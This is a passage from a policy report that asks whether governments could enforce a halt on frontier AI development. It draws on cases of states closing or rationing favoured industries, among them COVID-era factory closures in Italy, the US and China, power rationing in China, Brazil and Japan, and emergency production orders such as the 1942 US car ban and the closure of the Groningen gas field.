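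Death rates are also a poor guide to whether a government can close a factory it wants to keep. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) found across 108 countries that authoritarian states did not necessarily have fewer deaths once it adjusted for how openly governments publish data. A later study, *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted all deaths above the normal number and found fewer in more democratic countries.

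### Italy's list

On 21 March 2020, with Lombardy's hospitals overwhelmed, the Italian prime minister announced that the country would close all non-essential production. His office issued the decree the next day (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2020), and firms had until 25 March to wind down.

An annex to the decree listed the sectors that could stay open. Any other firm could continue if its staff worked remotely. A firm that supplied a permitted sector could continue after notifying the prefect, the national government's representative in the province, and naming the customers it served. Aerospace, defence and other activities of strategic importance to the economy could continue with the prefect's authorisation.

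The rule for suppliers mattered most, because nearly every manufacturer supplies somebody who supplies a hospital or a food company. Once a firm had notified the prefect, it could keep working unless the prefect ordered it to stop. By 8 April prefects had received 105,727 notices, according to an Interior Ministry circular reported by Blitz Quotidiano. They had suspended 2,296 firms, or about 2 per cent, and were still examining 38,534. The circular proposed that the finance police use databases and visits to check whether firms belonged to a permitted sector or supplied one.

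Most of those firms may have been telling the truth. But the rule let each company declare itself essential and left officials to disprove it later, and after two weeks they had fallen far behind. A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep its chips running by declaring that they served hospitals or the army. Officials would have far fewer sites to check, perhaps dozens instead of a hundred thousand, but telling training from inference at a site is harder than reading a supplier's invoices.

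The exemptions were a political bargain from the start. The local branches of Italy's three main union confederations, CGIL CISL UIL Cremona (2020), accused the government of widening the list of exemptions after it had spoken to the unions on the Saturday, and blamed pressure from Confindustria, the employers' federation. They backed a strike by metal and chemical workers planned for the Wednesday. In CGIL CISL UIL Lombardia's *Lombardia CGIL*, the same unions' regional leaders complained that the decree in effect gave firms the final say on what to produce. Employers protested that the closure could freeze around 70 per cent of Italy's productive base. The government trimmed the list on 25 March after talks with the unions.

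Lombardy, the region with the most industry and the most deaths, was more willing to shut down than the national government was. Its regional government had issued a stricter order on 21 March, and Assogiocattoli (2020), the toy makers' association, told its members that parts of the national decree were meant to neutralise that order.

*Gli occupati costretti a casa per la chiusura delle attività* (2020), by the labour consultants' association Consulenti del Lavoro, estimated that Italy's March decrees had suspended the work of 1.6 million people in Lombardy, or 37.5 per cent of everyone employed there, not counting firms that closed by choice. Italian industrial output in April 2020 was 42.5 per cent below its level a year earlier, according to the national statistics office. Some of that drop came from lost orders and broken supply chains, so it overstates the effect of the closure. The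 government extended the closure twice and let manufacturing restart on 4 May, six weeks after ordering it to stop.

### Meat and cars in the United States

In the United States, local governments did most of the closing, and higher levels of government sometimes pushed to keep factories open. By late April 2020 the virus was spreading fast among slaughterhouse workers, who stood shoulder to shoulder. Some plants shut at the request of local officials, and others because too few people came to work. At the low point the industry was slaughtering about 40 per cent fewer cattle and pigs than a year before.

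On 28 April President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry. It told the secretary of agriculture to ensure that meat processors kept operating under federal safety guidance. The order mainly shielded plants from local health departments. It did not force any particular plant to open, and it could not make frightened workers turn up. In 2022 a House of Representatives subcommittee published emails showing that the industry had sent the administration its own draft of such an order about a week before Trump signed his. By 9 June the Agriculture Department reported that plants were running at more than 95 per cent of the previous year's level. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the order, since companies were also putting up partitions, testing workers and paying bonuses.

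Within weeks of the first meat plant closures, Trump used his emergency power to keep production going, and the companies had a draft order ready. They could argue that people would run short of food without them, which few AI firms could credibly claim. Still, the episode shows how quickly an emergency power that could close an industry can be used to protect it instead.

Tesla defied a county government's shutdown order at its car plant in Fremont, California. Alameda County ordered residents to stay at home from 17 March 2020. The county sheriff said that Tesla was not an essential business, but production continued until 23 March. The plant then closed for seven weeks except for basic upkeep. In early May the governor allowed manufacturing to resume across California but let counties keep stricter rules, and Alameda did. On 9 May Tesla sued, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened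 to move the headquarters out of the state. Two days later he announced that the plant was running despite the order and asked that, if anyone was arrested, it be only him.

Nobody arrested Musk. President Trump publicly called for the plant to open, and the county accepted a safety plan that let Tesla resume normal production from 18 May. Tesla dropped its suit, but moved its headquarters to Texas the following year. The county's legal position was arguably sound, but it had no support from higher levels of government when enforcing its order would have meant sending police into a factory with 10,000 workers.

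### Factories with beds

Chinese governments had far more power to close factories. Local officials had shown during the 2021 power cuts that they could stop whole industrial districts, and during outbreaks they could confine everyone in a city to their homes. They could also keep a chosen factory running, usually through a "closed loop" in which workers lived, ate and took tests on the factory site or in guarded dormitories and had no contact with the rest of the city. In Wuhan in early 2020, the state-backed chipmaker Yangtze Memory kept producing when almost nobody could go to work.

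Shanghai closed its eastern half on 28 March 2022 and its western half on 1 April. The city government had promised to close each half for only a few days, but most of the city's 25 million people stayed confined until 1 June. In mid-April the national industry ministry gave 666 firms in the city priority to restart, mostly in chips, cars, equipment and medicine. Tesla's Shanghai plant, which had stopped on the first day of the closure, restarted on 19 April with about 8,000 workers, many of whom slept on the factory floor. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, kept its plants in the city running throughout with staff who lived on site.

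Exempting a factory did not restore its output, because suppliers and lorry drivers were still shut in. Tesla sold 1,512 cars from the plant in April, against 65,814 in March, and in May it ran short of parts and halted most of its production again. Shanghai's industrial output in April was 61.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, a deeper fall than Italy's. Officials responded by exempting more than a thousand further firms. Italy had let suppliers stay open for much the same reason, since exempting a factory does little if its suppliers are closed.

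The closed loop broke down most visibly in Zhengzhou, where Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, employed about 200,000 people at a complex that assembles most of the world's high-end iPhones. The *New York Times* estimated in 2016 that the local government had attracted the plant with more than $1.5 billion in help with buildings and housing. When infections appeared in October 2022, Foxconn sealed the site and kept production going. At the end of the month, workers began climbing the fences and walking home along motorways. In early November, the authorities locked down the surrounding district for a week but let the factory keep running.

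Officials in towns and villages across the province then helped refill the plant by recruiting workers for Foxconn, and some urged army veterans to sign up. On 22 and 23 November, new recruits who believed the company had changed the terms of their pay fought with guards and police. Foxconn apologised for what it called a technical error and paid people to leave. Its revenue that month fell 11.4 per cent from the year before. Neither the city nor the province had ever ordered the plant to stop, and the workers came closer to stopping it than either government did.

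### How zero-COVID ended

For almost three years, China tried to stamp out every outbreak under its zero-COVID policy. Xi Jinping defended the policy at the Communist Party congress in October 2022, and the government eased some rules on 11 November. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, which was under lockdown. Protesters in several cities then demanded an end to the lockdowns, and a few demanded that Xi step down. The government abandoned most compulsory testing and quarantine on 7 December and opened the borders in January. It had prepared so little that hospitals ran short of fever medicine, and independent researchers have put the death toll in the two months after the December changes at between one and two million.

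China's leaders faced several pressures at once. The Omicron variant spread so easily that closures cost more and achieved less. The economy grew by 3 per cent in 2022 against a target of about 5.5 per cent, and local governments were spending heavily on tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, had written to Chinese leaders after the Zhengzhou unrest to warn that strict controls endangered the country's place in global supply chains. Gou's spokesperson denied it. The leadership deliberates in private, so outsiders cannot say which pressure mattered most.

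The pattern, including the abrupt restart, matches the prediction for an unconstrained state with a strong administration. No court or parliament had to agree to the reversal, which came less than two months after the party had publicly staked its reputation on the old policy. A rival government could take the three years of enforcement as a reason to trust a Chinese halt, but the sudden reversal is a reason to doubt that it would last.

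### Did the strongest states close their favourites?

| Case | Did activity stop? | How fast? | Who was exempt? | How long did it hold? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian industry, 2020 | In part; output in April was 42.5 per cent down on the year | Three days | Listed sectors and their suppliers; defence and aerospace | Six weeks | A dated reopening as infections fell |
| American meat plants, 2020 | In part; slaughter fell by about 40 per cent | Over several weeks, plant by plant | In effect, the whole industry after 28 April | Days to weeks at each plant | A federal order, new safety measures and returning workers |
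| Tesla in Fremont, 2020 | Yes | Six days | Basic upkeep | Seven weeks | Open defiance, then a deal with the county |
| Factories in Shanghai, 2022 | Mostly; output in April was 61.5 per cent down on the year | Days | Chipmakers at first, then 666 listed firms and their suppliers | Three weeks for Tesla, two months for the city | The priority list, then falling infections |
| Foxconn in Zhengzhou, 2022 | No; output fell when workers fled | No order to stop | The plant itself | Not applicable | The closed loop ended with zero-COVID in December |

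Of the favoured firms in the table, Tesla's Fremont plant stood idle longest, and it was closed by a county government. Shanghai, which had far more power over its residents, had Tesla's other big plant running again in three weeks. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because when Fremont closed in 2020 nobody knew how dangerous the virus was or how to run a factory safely around it. But the Zhengzhou case fits the same pattern. In these cases, a state that could confine 25 million people could also arrange the food, tests, beds and recruits needed to keep a factory it valued open.

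These cases may not generalise. They are well known because somebody fought over them, while the many favoured firms that closed without dispute left less of a record. Car plants across Europe, for example, shut in March 2020, often on their owners' initiative. A handful of cases cannot show how common such disputes were.

Pandemic rules aimed to keep people apart, and a factory whose workers lived on site could run at full speed and still meet that aim, at least on paper. The exemptions were therefore partly a way of applying the policy. An AI halt would aim to stop the work itself, so exempting a site that does frontier training would openly contradict it. Governments that protected car plants in 2022 might find it harder to justify protecting a data centre. They might also define the halt so that the sites they valued fell outside it, as Italy did with its list of sectors. An order that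 stopped training but allowed "defence applications" or "safety research" would need an official to decide who qualified, and the applicants would know far more about their own computing than the official.

### When rivals keep running

The pandemic struck nearly every country within a few weeks, so a government that shut its factories in March 2020 could expect its competitors to be shutting theirs. A government that halted AI development might see a rival pull ahead. On this view, the 2020 closures show what states will do when others are doing the same, but they are little evidence of what one state would do alone.

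The statistics largely support the objection. Each neighbour that acted made the next government act sooner, and officials feared looking negligent if they lagged behind. A government that is slow to halt AI may instead look like it is winning. A lockdown also saved lives at home whatever the neighbours did. If the danger from AI comes from models built anywhere, a state that stops alone removes only its own share of the risk, so it gives up the same income for a smaller benefit.

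During the pandemic, China came close to maintaining a shutdown alone. By the spring of 2022 the United States and most of Europe had dropped nearly all their restrictions, but China kept its own for most of the year despite heavy economic losses. So a state can bear the losses from restraint alone when its leaders have tied their standing to it. But China shielded the firms that competed abroad, such as chipmakers, car plants and phone assemblers, and asked restaurants, small shops and households to absorb the losses. The state was willing to be poorer for a while but much less willing to lose ground to foreign rivals, and it would fear that most in AI.

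Competition also weakened the smaller shutdowns. Alameda County's order became hardest to defend just as other places reopened, and the county let Tesla resume on 18 May, the same day the Detroit carmakers restarted.

The objection does not rule out a shared fright that leads several governments to halt AI work at once. Most governments in 2020 acted before they had many deaths of their own, because they had seen the hospitals of Wuhan and Lombardy. A visible AI disaster in one country might likewise lead several others to order halts within the same fortnight, and these could spread as quickly as the shutdowns of March 2020. A precautionary halt would lack that pressure. Even in March 2020, though, governments that were closing nearly everything else kept their arms makers at work. Italy's decree allowed aerospace and defence to continue, and two days earlier the Pentagon had told American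 defence contractors to maintain their normal schedules. Military data centres are the most likely exemption from an AI halt, and they are also the sites that a rival would most want to see closed.

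## Power rationing: how governments cut supply to industry

A government that controls the electricity supply can have an engineer cut off a plant from a control room, whereas Alameda County could have closed Tesla's factory only by sending in police. Few factories can run without electricity, and hardly any can store enough to keep operating for long. Officials can also check the meter to see whether the owner obeyed, while Italy's prefects mostly had to take owners at their word.

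Electricity can also be cut by degrees. A utility can limit a plant to 85 per cent of what it used last year, whereas police can only close the plant or leave it open. Rationing is therefore the most direct way to slow a plant, and a deep enough cut will halt it. It affects plants that are already running, unlike the limits several governments have placed on new data centres' access to the grid.

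A meter does not show what the electricity is used for. If a data centre loses 15 per cent of its power, its owner will first cut the work it values least. A developer that cares most about its next model could keep training it and turn some users away.

### Ways to share out a shortage

ESMAP's *Implementing Power Rationing in a Sensible Way* (2005), a study from a World Bank energy programme, explains that the right way to ration power depends on the type of shortage. In a capacity shortage, there are too few working power stations to meet demand in the busiest hours, and moving work to the night solves the problem. In an energy shortage, the water or fuel is running out, and saving electricity helps equally at any hour.

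Rotating cuts, in which the grid operator disconnects one district after another for a few hours, need almost no preparation. They cut off a bakery and a chip factory alike, and they save less energy than they interrupt because customers make up some of the lost use when power returns. Quotas give each customer a share of its past use and let it decide what to switch off. They take longer to design and need a penalty for exceeding them, such as a surcharge, a fine or disconnection. Governments usually add a priority list to either method. In China, a 2011 regulation puts households ahead of industry.

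### China, 2021: a target and a coal shortage

China's "dual control" policy sets targets for total energy use and for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output. The central government divides the targets among the provinces, which pass them down to cities and large firms. Officials' careers depend partly on meeting them. The national goal was to cut energy intensity by 13.5 per cent between 2020 and 2025, or just under 3 per cent a year.

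In August 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, reported that about two-thirds of provincial-level regions had missed their energy targets for the first half of the year. According to Caixin's *How China Stumbled Into a Giant Energy Shortage* (2021), it gave nine of them, including the industrial provinces of Jiangsu and Guangdong, its highest warning because their energy intensity had risen. Ten others, including Zhejiang, got a second-level warning.

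A province that falls behind on an annual target has to cut harder the longer it waits. Suppose it must lower its intensity by 3 per cent over the year, but intensity rises by 1 per cent in the first half. It then needs a fall of about 7 per cent in the second half. If intensity is still up 1 per cent in the third quarter, it needs a fall of about 15 per cent in the fourth.

The quickest way to lower intensity is to stop plants that use a lot of power and earn little. In Zhejiang, eight industries used 43 per cent of the electricity and produced 13 per cent of output, so closing them all would have cut electricity use per unit of output by about a third. On 21 September the authorities there ordered 161 textile and dyeing firms to stop at once until the end of the month, when the quarter also ended. "When the order came, the textiles were already in the dye vats," a local expert told Caixin.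 Officials soon let some firms restart. In Jiangsu, a steel executive said his plant had to close for more than two weeks from 11 September.

Elsewhere, there was a real shortage of electricity. Electricity use rose by 13.8 per cent in the first eight months of 2021 as China took manufacturing orders from countries where the pandemic had closed factories. Coal prices almost doubled between January and late September, but the government held down the price of electricity. Coal-fired power stations therefore lost money on what they generated, and some had reason to report a fault and stay offline.

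By the end of September 2021, power cuts had affected about 20 provinces. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021) collected Chinese press accounts of the causes. In Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Yunnan, officials were over-enforcing the "dual control" energy targets. In Guangdong, Hunan and Anhui, factories had to work off-peak because power was short. The three north-eastern provinces were short of coal and wind power, and were the only ones where households lost power. The energy economist Xunpeng Shi said of the provinces chasing targets that "they enforce power rationing even when there is not a shortage". Goldman Sachs estimated that the cuts affected 44 per cent of China's industrial activity.

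Beijing had already begun to soften the policy. On 16 September the planning agency kept both targets but excused provinces from the assessment if they met a stricter intensity goal, and it reserved the right to manage the energy use of "key national projects". Zhejiang still issued its stop order five days later. In October, with winter approaching and economic growth down to 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, Beijing retreated more openly. The agency told coal mines to "produce as much coal as they can" and forbade anyone to shut them, although earlier in the year some regions had pressed mines to produce less, according to Pandaily's *Power Crunch Poses Challenges to China's Economic Recovery as Winter Approaches*. From 15 October it also let the price of coal-fired power rise by up to 20 per cent above the benchmark, double the previous limit.

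The episode is good evidence that Beijing can get provinces to stop factories within a day by attaching officials' careers to a number. It is also a warning about what the number does. A quarterly cap on compute might produce chips that sit idle in late September and run flat out in October. And an intensity target would steer officials away from data centres, which earn a great deal for each unit of electricity. (The bitcoin miners whom ten Chinese authorities moved against in the same month were the target of an order against one industry, which is a different thing.)

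### Brazil, 2001–02: quotas with a price

In 2001 Brazil got most of its electricity from dams. Investment in power stations had lagged for years, and by the time rationing began a drought had left the reservoirs about 30 per cent full. The government ignored the falling levels until the rains failed again, then moved quickly. In mid-May President Cardoso created a crisis board by provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law while Congress considers it. The board could override the regulator and set special tariffs. Within days it published the quotas, which took effect at the start of June.

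Most customers had to limit their electricity use to a percentage of what they had used in the same season a year earlier. The cap was 80 per cent for small firms and for homes that used more than 100 kilowatt-hours a month, 90 per cent for farms, and 65 per cent for government offices. Larger industrial and commercial users had caps of between 70 and 85 per cent, depending on their business. The poorest homes did not have to cut their use, but they earned a bonus if they did.

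A household that went over its quota a second time lost its supply for three days. A small or medium-sized firm lost a day of supply for every 3 per cent it used above its quota and paid the wholesale price, about US$300 per megawatt-hour, for the excess. The initial rules set the same price for the largest users, those above 2.5 megawatts, but did not provide for disconnecting them.

Electricity use in Brazil's south-east and centre-west fell by 21 per cent between May and June. From June to December the rationed regions used about 20 per cent less than a year before, and Brazil had no rotating blackouts. California, which relied largely on rebates and publicity in its 2000–01 crisis, saved an estimated 14 per cent and had blackouts, according to the World Bank's *Best Practices for Market-Based Power Rationing*.

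Either Congress or the courts could have stopped the programme. At the end of June the Supreme Court voted 8 to 2 to suspend all lower-court challenges until it ruled, which in practice kept the quotas in force. Utilities were more lenient. By October Eletropaulo, which served 4.7 million customers, had granted 559,623 of the 667,481 requests it had received to revise a quota. Rationing survived this leniency because most requests concerned new addresses, building work or extra people in the house, rather than factories trying to protect their profits.

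Savings shrank over time, falling in the north-east from 24 per cent in early July to 10 per cent in early October, and the government resorted to declaring extra public holidays. Rationing ended in February 2002, after the rains returned. Electricity use recovered gradually, and a decade later average household consumption was still below its old level.

Large customers could sell any quota they did not need. The price in the official auctions began at 595 reais per megawatt-hour, about US$250, and settled near 100 reais by mid-October as firms found cheaper ways to save power. A finance ministry study had forecast that fixed quotas would take 2 percentage points off economic growth and that ideal trading would reduce the loss to 0.8 points. Nobody could check the forecast afterwards because most trades were private.

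When power quotas can be traded, electricity goes to whoever will pay most. ESMAP judged that an aluminium plant would probably shut down if power cost more than US$50 per megawatt-hour, while a computer centre might pay more than US$5,000. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a 100-megawatt AI site at full capacity takes in roughly $2,700 per megawatt-hour, about ten times the peak price of a Brazilian quota. Data centres would therefore keep running and pay smelters to stop. A government that wanted to slow AI would have to bar AI firms from buying quota or set a separate quota for them.

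### Japan, summer 2011: a legal order with exemptions

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power stations across eastern Japan, including the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The government expected supply in the east to fall 7.3 per cent short of the previous summer's peak demand (Cabinet Secretariat, 2011). Because the shortage was one of capacity, the remedy was to use less electricity on hot afternoons.

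The Electricity Business Act already let the government restrict electricity use, but no government had done so for 37 years. On 25 May ministers announced that they would invoke it. From 1 July, customers with contracts of 500 kilowatts or more in the areas around Tokyo and in Tohoku, to the north, had to use 15 per cent less than the summer before between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. on weekdays. A deliberate breach carried a fine of up to 1 million yen (about US$12,000), a trivial sum for a carmaker. The government only asked small firms, households and customers in the rest of the country to cut their use.

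Large users complied with little resistance. Power Magazine reported that demand on the first day was about 15 per cent lower than a year earlier around Tokyo and 22 per cent lower in Tohoku. Firms knew that the alternative was blackouts, and after the disaster few would have wanted the public to see them taking more than their share. The fine was so small that fear of punishment can hardly explain their compliance.

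Japan's government first planned a 25 per cent cut in power use, but lowered it to 15 per cent after the Tokyo utility found more capacity and companies objected, according to Japan for Sustainability (2011), an environmental group. About 30 kinds of business, including hospitals, railways and data centres, were exempt or had an easier target. Even after losing power stations, the government thus treated computing as essential in 2011, when far less depended on it than today.

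The government lifted the order in early September, ahead of the planned 22 September end date. The industry minister thanked companies and said he meant to avoid another such order in the winter.

| Case | Did activity stop? | How fast? | Who was exempt? | How long did it hold? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and dyeing firms in Zhejiang, 2021 | Yes, at 161 firms | At once | None at first; some firms restarted early | Ten days at most | The date in the order, at the end of the quarter |
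| Brazil, 2001–02 | Throttled; use fell by about 20 per cent | About two weeks from decree to quotas | Homes using little power; easier quotas for farms | Nine months | Rain |
| Eastern Japan, 2011 | Throttled; demand fell by 15 per cent or more | Five weeks from announcement to order | About 30 kinds of business, wholly or partly, including data centres | Just over two months | The end of summer |

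The two democracies moved faster than veto player theory would suggest. Both already had a legal power that let the executive act first. In both, the delay came before the decision, while officials hoped for rain or counted power stations.

### What shortages cost factories

Each of these programmes happened once, which is too little evidence to estimate how much a given cut costs a typical plant. Economists have instead studied countries where shortages come and go. Simple comparisons mislead because a boom raises demand for electricity and so causes shortages. In raw Indian data, for example, factories earn slightly more in years when power is scarcer.

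*How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2014) uses the weather to separate the effect of shortages from changes in demand for factories' goods. When rivers and reservoirs are full, a state that depends on hydropower has fewer shortages, whatever the demand for its factories' goods. The paper controls for local rainfall, which affects farm incomes, and applies the method to India's official survey of manufacturers from 1992 to 2010. Each extra percentage point of shortage cut the average plant's revenue by 1.1 per cent. At India's average shortage in 2005, about 7 per cent, the paper's model estimates a loss of 5.6 per cent of revenue and 9.5 per cent of producer surplus, which is roughly profit before fixed costs.

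Productivity fell much less, because a plant that stops does not use up its materials. For a plant without a generator, their model gives the change in productivity as

$$\Delta \ln(\text{productivity}) = (1-\alpha_M-\alpha_E)\,\ln(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the time that the power is off, and $\alpha_M$ and $\alpha_E$ measure how much materials and electricity contribute to output. The averages in India were 0.71 and 0.019, so a plant that lost power 1 per cent of the time lost only about 0.27 per cent of its productivity. A mill can leave the thread on the looms until the power comes back.

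A data centre would save almost nothing on materials during a power cut, and its chips age whether or not they run, so by the same formula it would lose close to the full 1 per cent. Rationing would therefore hurt data centre owners more than it hurts most manufacturers, and give them more reason to look for a way to avoid it.

Shortages also put firms off building, so an unreliable supply can slow construction somewhat even without a government order. Cheng and Shi's *The Power Crunch and Firms' Anticipatory Investment* used monthly surveys of some 7,000 small and medium-sized manufacturers in Zhejiang in 2015–16. Firms that perceived a power shortage were between 15 and 50 per cent less likely to invest over the next three months, depending on the method, and the smallest firms cut back most. The firms reported both shortages and investment themselves, and a pessimistic manager might answer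 both questions negatively, but the result held when Cheng and Shi used extreme temperatures to isolate the effect of shortages. In India, too, electricity-intensive plants were somewhat less likely to open where shortages had worsened.

### Who loses power first

*High Temperature, Power Rationing, and Firm Performance* studies which electricity users Chinese officials cut off when a heatwave strains the grid. Hao, Huang and Zhang (2024) matched the tax records of about 171,000 manufacturers from 2007 to 2016 with local weather. Each day with an average temperature above 31°C, in place of a mild day, lowered a firm's annual electricity use by 0.72 per cent, even though heat raises household use.

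Firms used more electricity when rain had been plentiful in the months before the hottest month, in their province and in those that send it hydropower. This means that they had wanted more power and could not get it, and that heat was not simply making factories produce less. Rain that fell after the hottest month made no significant difference. Industrial electricity prices did not move with the heat, so firms were not responding to a higher bill.

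State-owned firms cut their power use more than private ones did, and neither size nor profit protected a firm. Hao and colleagues suggest that the government cuts power to its own companies first and otherwise cuts whole regions more or less at random. This fits the idea that a government can stop firms more easily when the chain of command is short. But the records are annual, so they don't show who ordered a cut or when.

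When power is short, governments can put homes ahead of even prized investors. In the heatwave of August 2022, Sichuan province suspended all factories in 19 of its 21 cities for six days, including plants belonging to Foxconn and Intel. Two months later, Zhengzhou kept Foxconn running through an outbreak. Zhengzhou could use a closed loop to keep the virus out of the factory, at least for a time, but Sichuan had no way to replace the missing electricity.

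Hao and colleagues think that supplying homes before industry makes economic sense. They estimate that 10 megawatt-hours of electricity are worth about $3,700 to households in a heatwave and about $1,000 to industry, although the household figure rests on a survey in one city. By that measure, a data centre that earns $27,000 from the same amount of electricity would get power before both homes and industry, but few governments would dare to ration on that basis.

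### Generators and other ways out

Factories most often get around power cuts by generating their own electricity. Indian factories produced electricity equal to 35 per cent of what they consumed, compared with about 16 per cent in the United States, even though generator power cost them about 50 per cent more than grid power. Large plants pay less per unit of generating capacity. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a generator's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.83, so one ten times as big costs less than seven times as much. In their simulations, small plants lost two to three times the share of profits that large plants did.

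Firms can also adapt to power shortages without generating more of their own electricity. *Electricity shortages and firm productivity* (Fisher-Vanden, Mansur and Wang, 2015) followed 23,000 energy-intensive Chinese firms from 1999 to 2004. As power grew scarcer, the firms began buying some of the parts and materials they had previously made. This raised their unit costs by 8 per cent but avoided large productivity losses. An earlier version of the study found no increase in self-generation.

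Japanese carmakers took Thursdays and Fridays off and worked at weekends, Tokyo Disney Resort installed generators, and some software firms opened offices in western Japan, where power was more plentiful.

AI developers could use most of these methods, some of them more easily than a factory can. A developer whose power is rationed could rent chips in another country and run its work there, buying computation instead of producing it. Moving work to nights or weekends would help less. A car plant can make up for a lost Thursday by working on Saturday, when it is normally idle, but a data centre that already runs around the clock has no spare hours.

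Generators are the most serious way around rationing, and some AI builders, such as xAI in Tennessee, have installed gas turbines before any government has tried to ration their power. A developer fighting to keep its turbines running would have far more at stake than an Indian mill owner with a diesel generator. Larger generators cost less per unit of power, so the largest AI sites are also the best placed to leave the grid.

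Past rationing rules would not stop firms from generating their own power. Japan wanted to reduce demand on the grid, so a firm that switched on its own generator was helping. If the aim were to slow AI, the same generator would undermine the limit. A government that used its rationing law this way would have to cap a site's electricity use from all sources, or cap its compute directly.

### Scarcity and will

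None of these governments wanted less industry. Brazil and Japan cut supply to avoid blackouts, which would have stopped many of the same factories in a less orderly way. In terms of the numerical example of a halt, the harm avoided stayed above the value of running at full power until the shortage ended, and then it dropped to nothing. Rationing like this needs no outside penalty to sustain it, so the fact that it lasted is weak evidence of whether a government would keep a promise it had come to regret.

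That reading is largely right, and the way the rationing ended supports it. The governments tried to end the shortages as soon as they could. Brazil contracted for emergency power stations while the quotas were still in force, and China ordered its mines to produce more coal. Rationing can last for years, as it did in Ghana from 2012 to 2015 (Abeberese 2017), but how long it lasts depends on the power supply rather than the government's resolve.

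Jiangsu and Zhejiang are the exception, because their officials stopped factories to meet a policy target even though they had electricity to supply them. This is the closest case in the record to a government slowing industry by choice. The stops were modest, lasting from days to a few weeks, and in Zhejiang they affected industries that the province had said it wanted to replace. Beijing prioritized growth once the wider power crisis began to hurt it.

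A power shortage could still give a government an opportunity to slow AI. AI data centres add to the strain on the grid, and a rule that puts homes first would be easier to defend in public than a judgement about the dangers of a future model. But the rule would lapse once enough new power stations opened, and AI developers would be the most eager to build them.

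## Emergency orders to cut or close favoured industries

Governments have also cut back or closed industries that had all the power and workers they needed. Their reasons have included a war, earthquakes, an oil spill, air pollution and distrust of a currency. Most of these orders resemble an AI halt more closely than lockdowns or power rationing do, because officials wanted less of the activity itself.

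### Cars and gold in 1942

American factories built about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943. The United States entered the Second World War on 8 December 1941. Donald Nelson, who ran the new War Production Board, banned the production of civilian cars and light trucks after 2 February 1942, and the last car left Ford's line eight days later. The government had postponed the ban from 15 January after more than 400 dealers met a House of Representatives committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government bans U.S. auto production* (1942).

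Persuasion had achieved little. In 1940 President Roosevelt had put William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, in charge of an advisory board on war production, but the board had no real authority. Alfred Sloan, who also ran General Motors, feared the cost of converting the plants and then converting them back, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Cars were selling well, and a company that converted alone would have lost customers to its competitors, a worry that a ban on all carmakers removed.

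The government also placed enormous orders with the factories for tanks, trucks and aircraft engines, paid for much of the new plant, and usually covered the manufacturers' costs plus a fee. In the numerical example of a halt, war work worth 9 units a year in the same factories would cut the cost of stopping from 10 to 1. The benefit of the halt would then exceed its cost even in the third year, and the halt would need no penalty to sustain it. The dealers, who had nothing to sell in place of cars, were the ones who lobbied.

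Production restarted in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The industry did not pass its 1941 output until 1948, partly because factories that had spent three years making weapons took time to convert back.

Gold mines had no war work to turn to. On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board ordered "non-essential" gold mines to close, hoping their miners and machinery would move to mining copper and other metals. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 to stop everything except the upkeep needed to keep a mine safe and accessible. Very small mines were exempt, and anyone who disobeyed risked a fine or prison. American gold output fell by about four-fifths between 1941 and 1944. The Board withdrew the order in the summer of 1945, but some mines never recovered, because the official gold price stayed at $35 an ounce while their costs rose.

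The owners sued for compensation and won in the U.S. Court of Claims in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The majority reasoned that the government had neither occupied nor used the mines, and that wartime regulation often causes losses that nobody compensates. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the order had in effect temporarily taken the mines.

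The ruling suggests that an American government could order data centres to switch off everything except cooling and security more cheaply than it could commandeer their chips for its own use, because commandeering looks much more like a taking of property, for which the constitution requires payment. A peacetime halt would be harder to defend in court than a wartime one, but in 2002 the Supreme Court also ruled that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

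### Groningen

The Groningen gas field, in the north of the Netherlands, was one of the largest in the world when drillers found it in 1959. The state took most of the profits, and the rest went to NAM, a joint company of Shell and Exxon (now ExxonMobil). Sixty years of extraction brought the treasury about €363 billion, according to *Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen.

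Extraction also caused earthquakes. Geographer Meent van der Sluis suggested the link after a tremor near Assen in 1986, and a NAM spokesman dismissed it as a fairy tale. NAM and the national weather institute accepted it only in 1993. In August 2012 a quake of magnitude 3.6, the strongest so far, struck the village of Huizinge, and damage claims rose from tens or hundreds a year to thousands.

In early 2013 the mining regulator advised the government to cut extraction as soon as realistically possible. The minister ordered more studies, and extraction reached record levels that year. The cuts began in 2014, when the field still produced 42.5 billion cubic metres. In 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the government's extraction decisions, which forced a lower cap. After another strong quake in January 2018, the cabinet decided to end extraction by 2030,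 and after one more in 2019 it brought the date forward to 2022. NAM stopped regular production in October 2023, and a law permanently closing the field took effect in April 2024.

It took more than five years from the Huizinge quake to the decision to close the field, and another six to make the closure permanent. The committee of inquiry concluded that the state had structurally ignored the interests of Groningen's residents, that money dominated the decisions, and that officials used security of supply as a smokescreen. It also concluded that the oil companies benefited from the economics ministry's confusion of roles, and that those involved had deliberately kept research on the field limited. A state that has invested in an industry can therefore delay stopping it, without ever refusing to, by not looking for the evidence that would justify a stop. So a ministry that promotes data centres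 would be a poor choice to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous.

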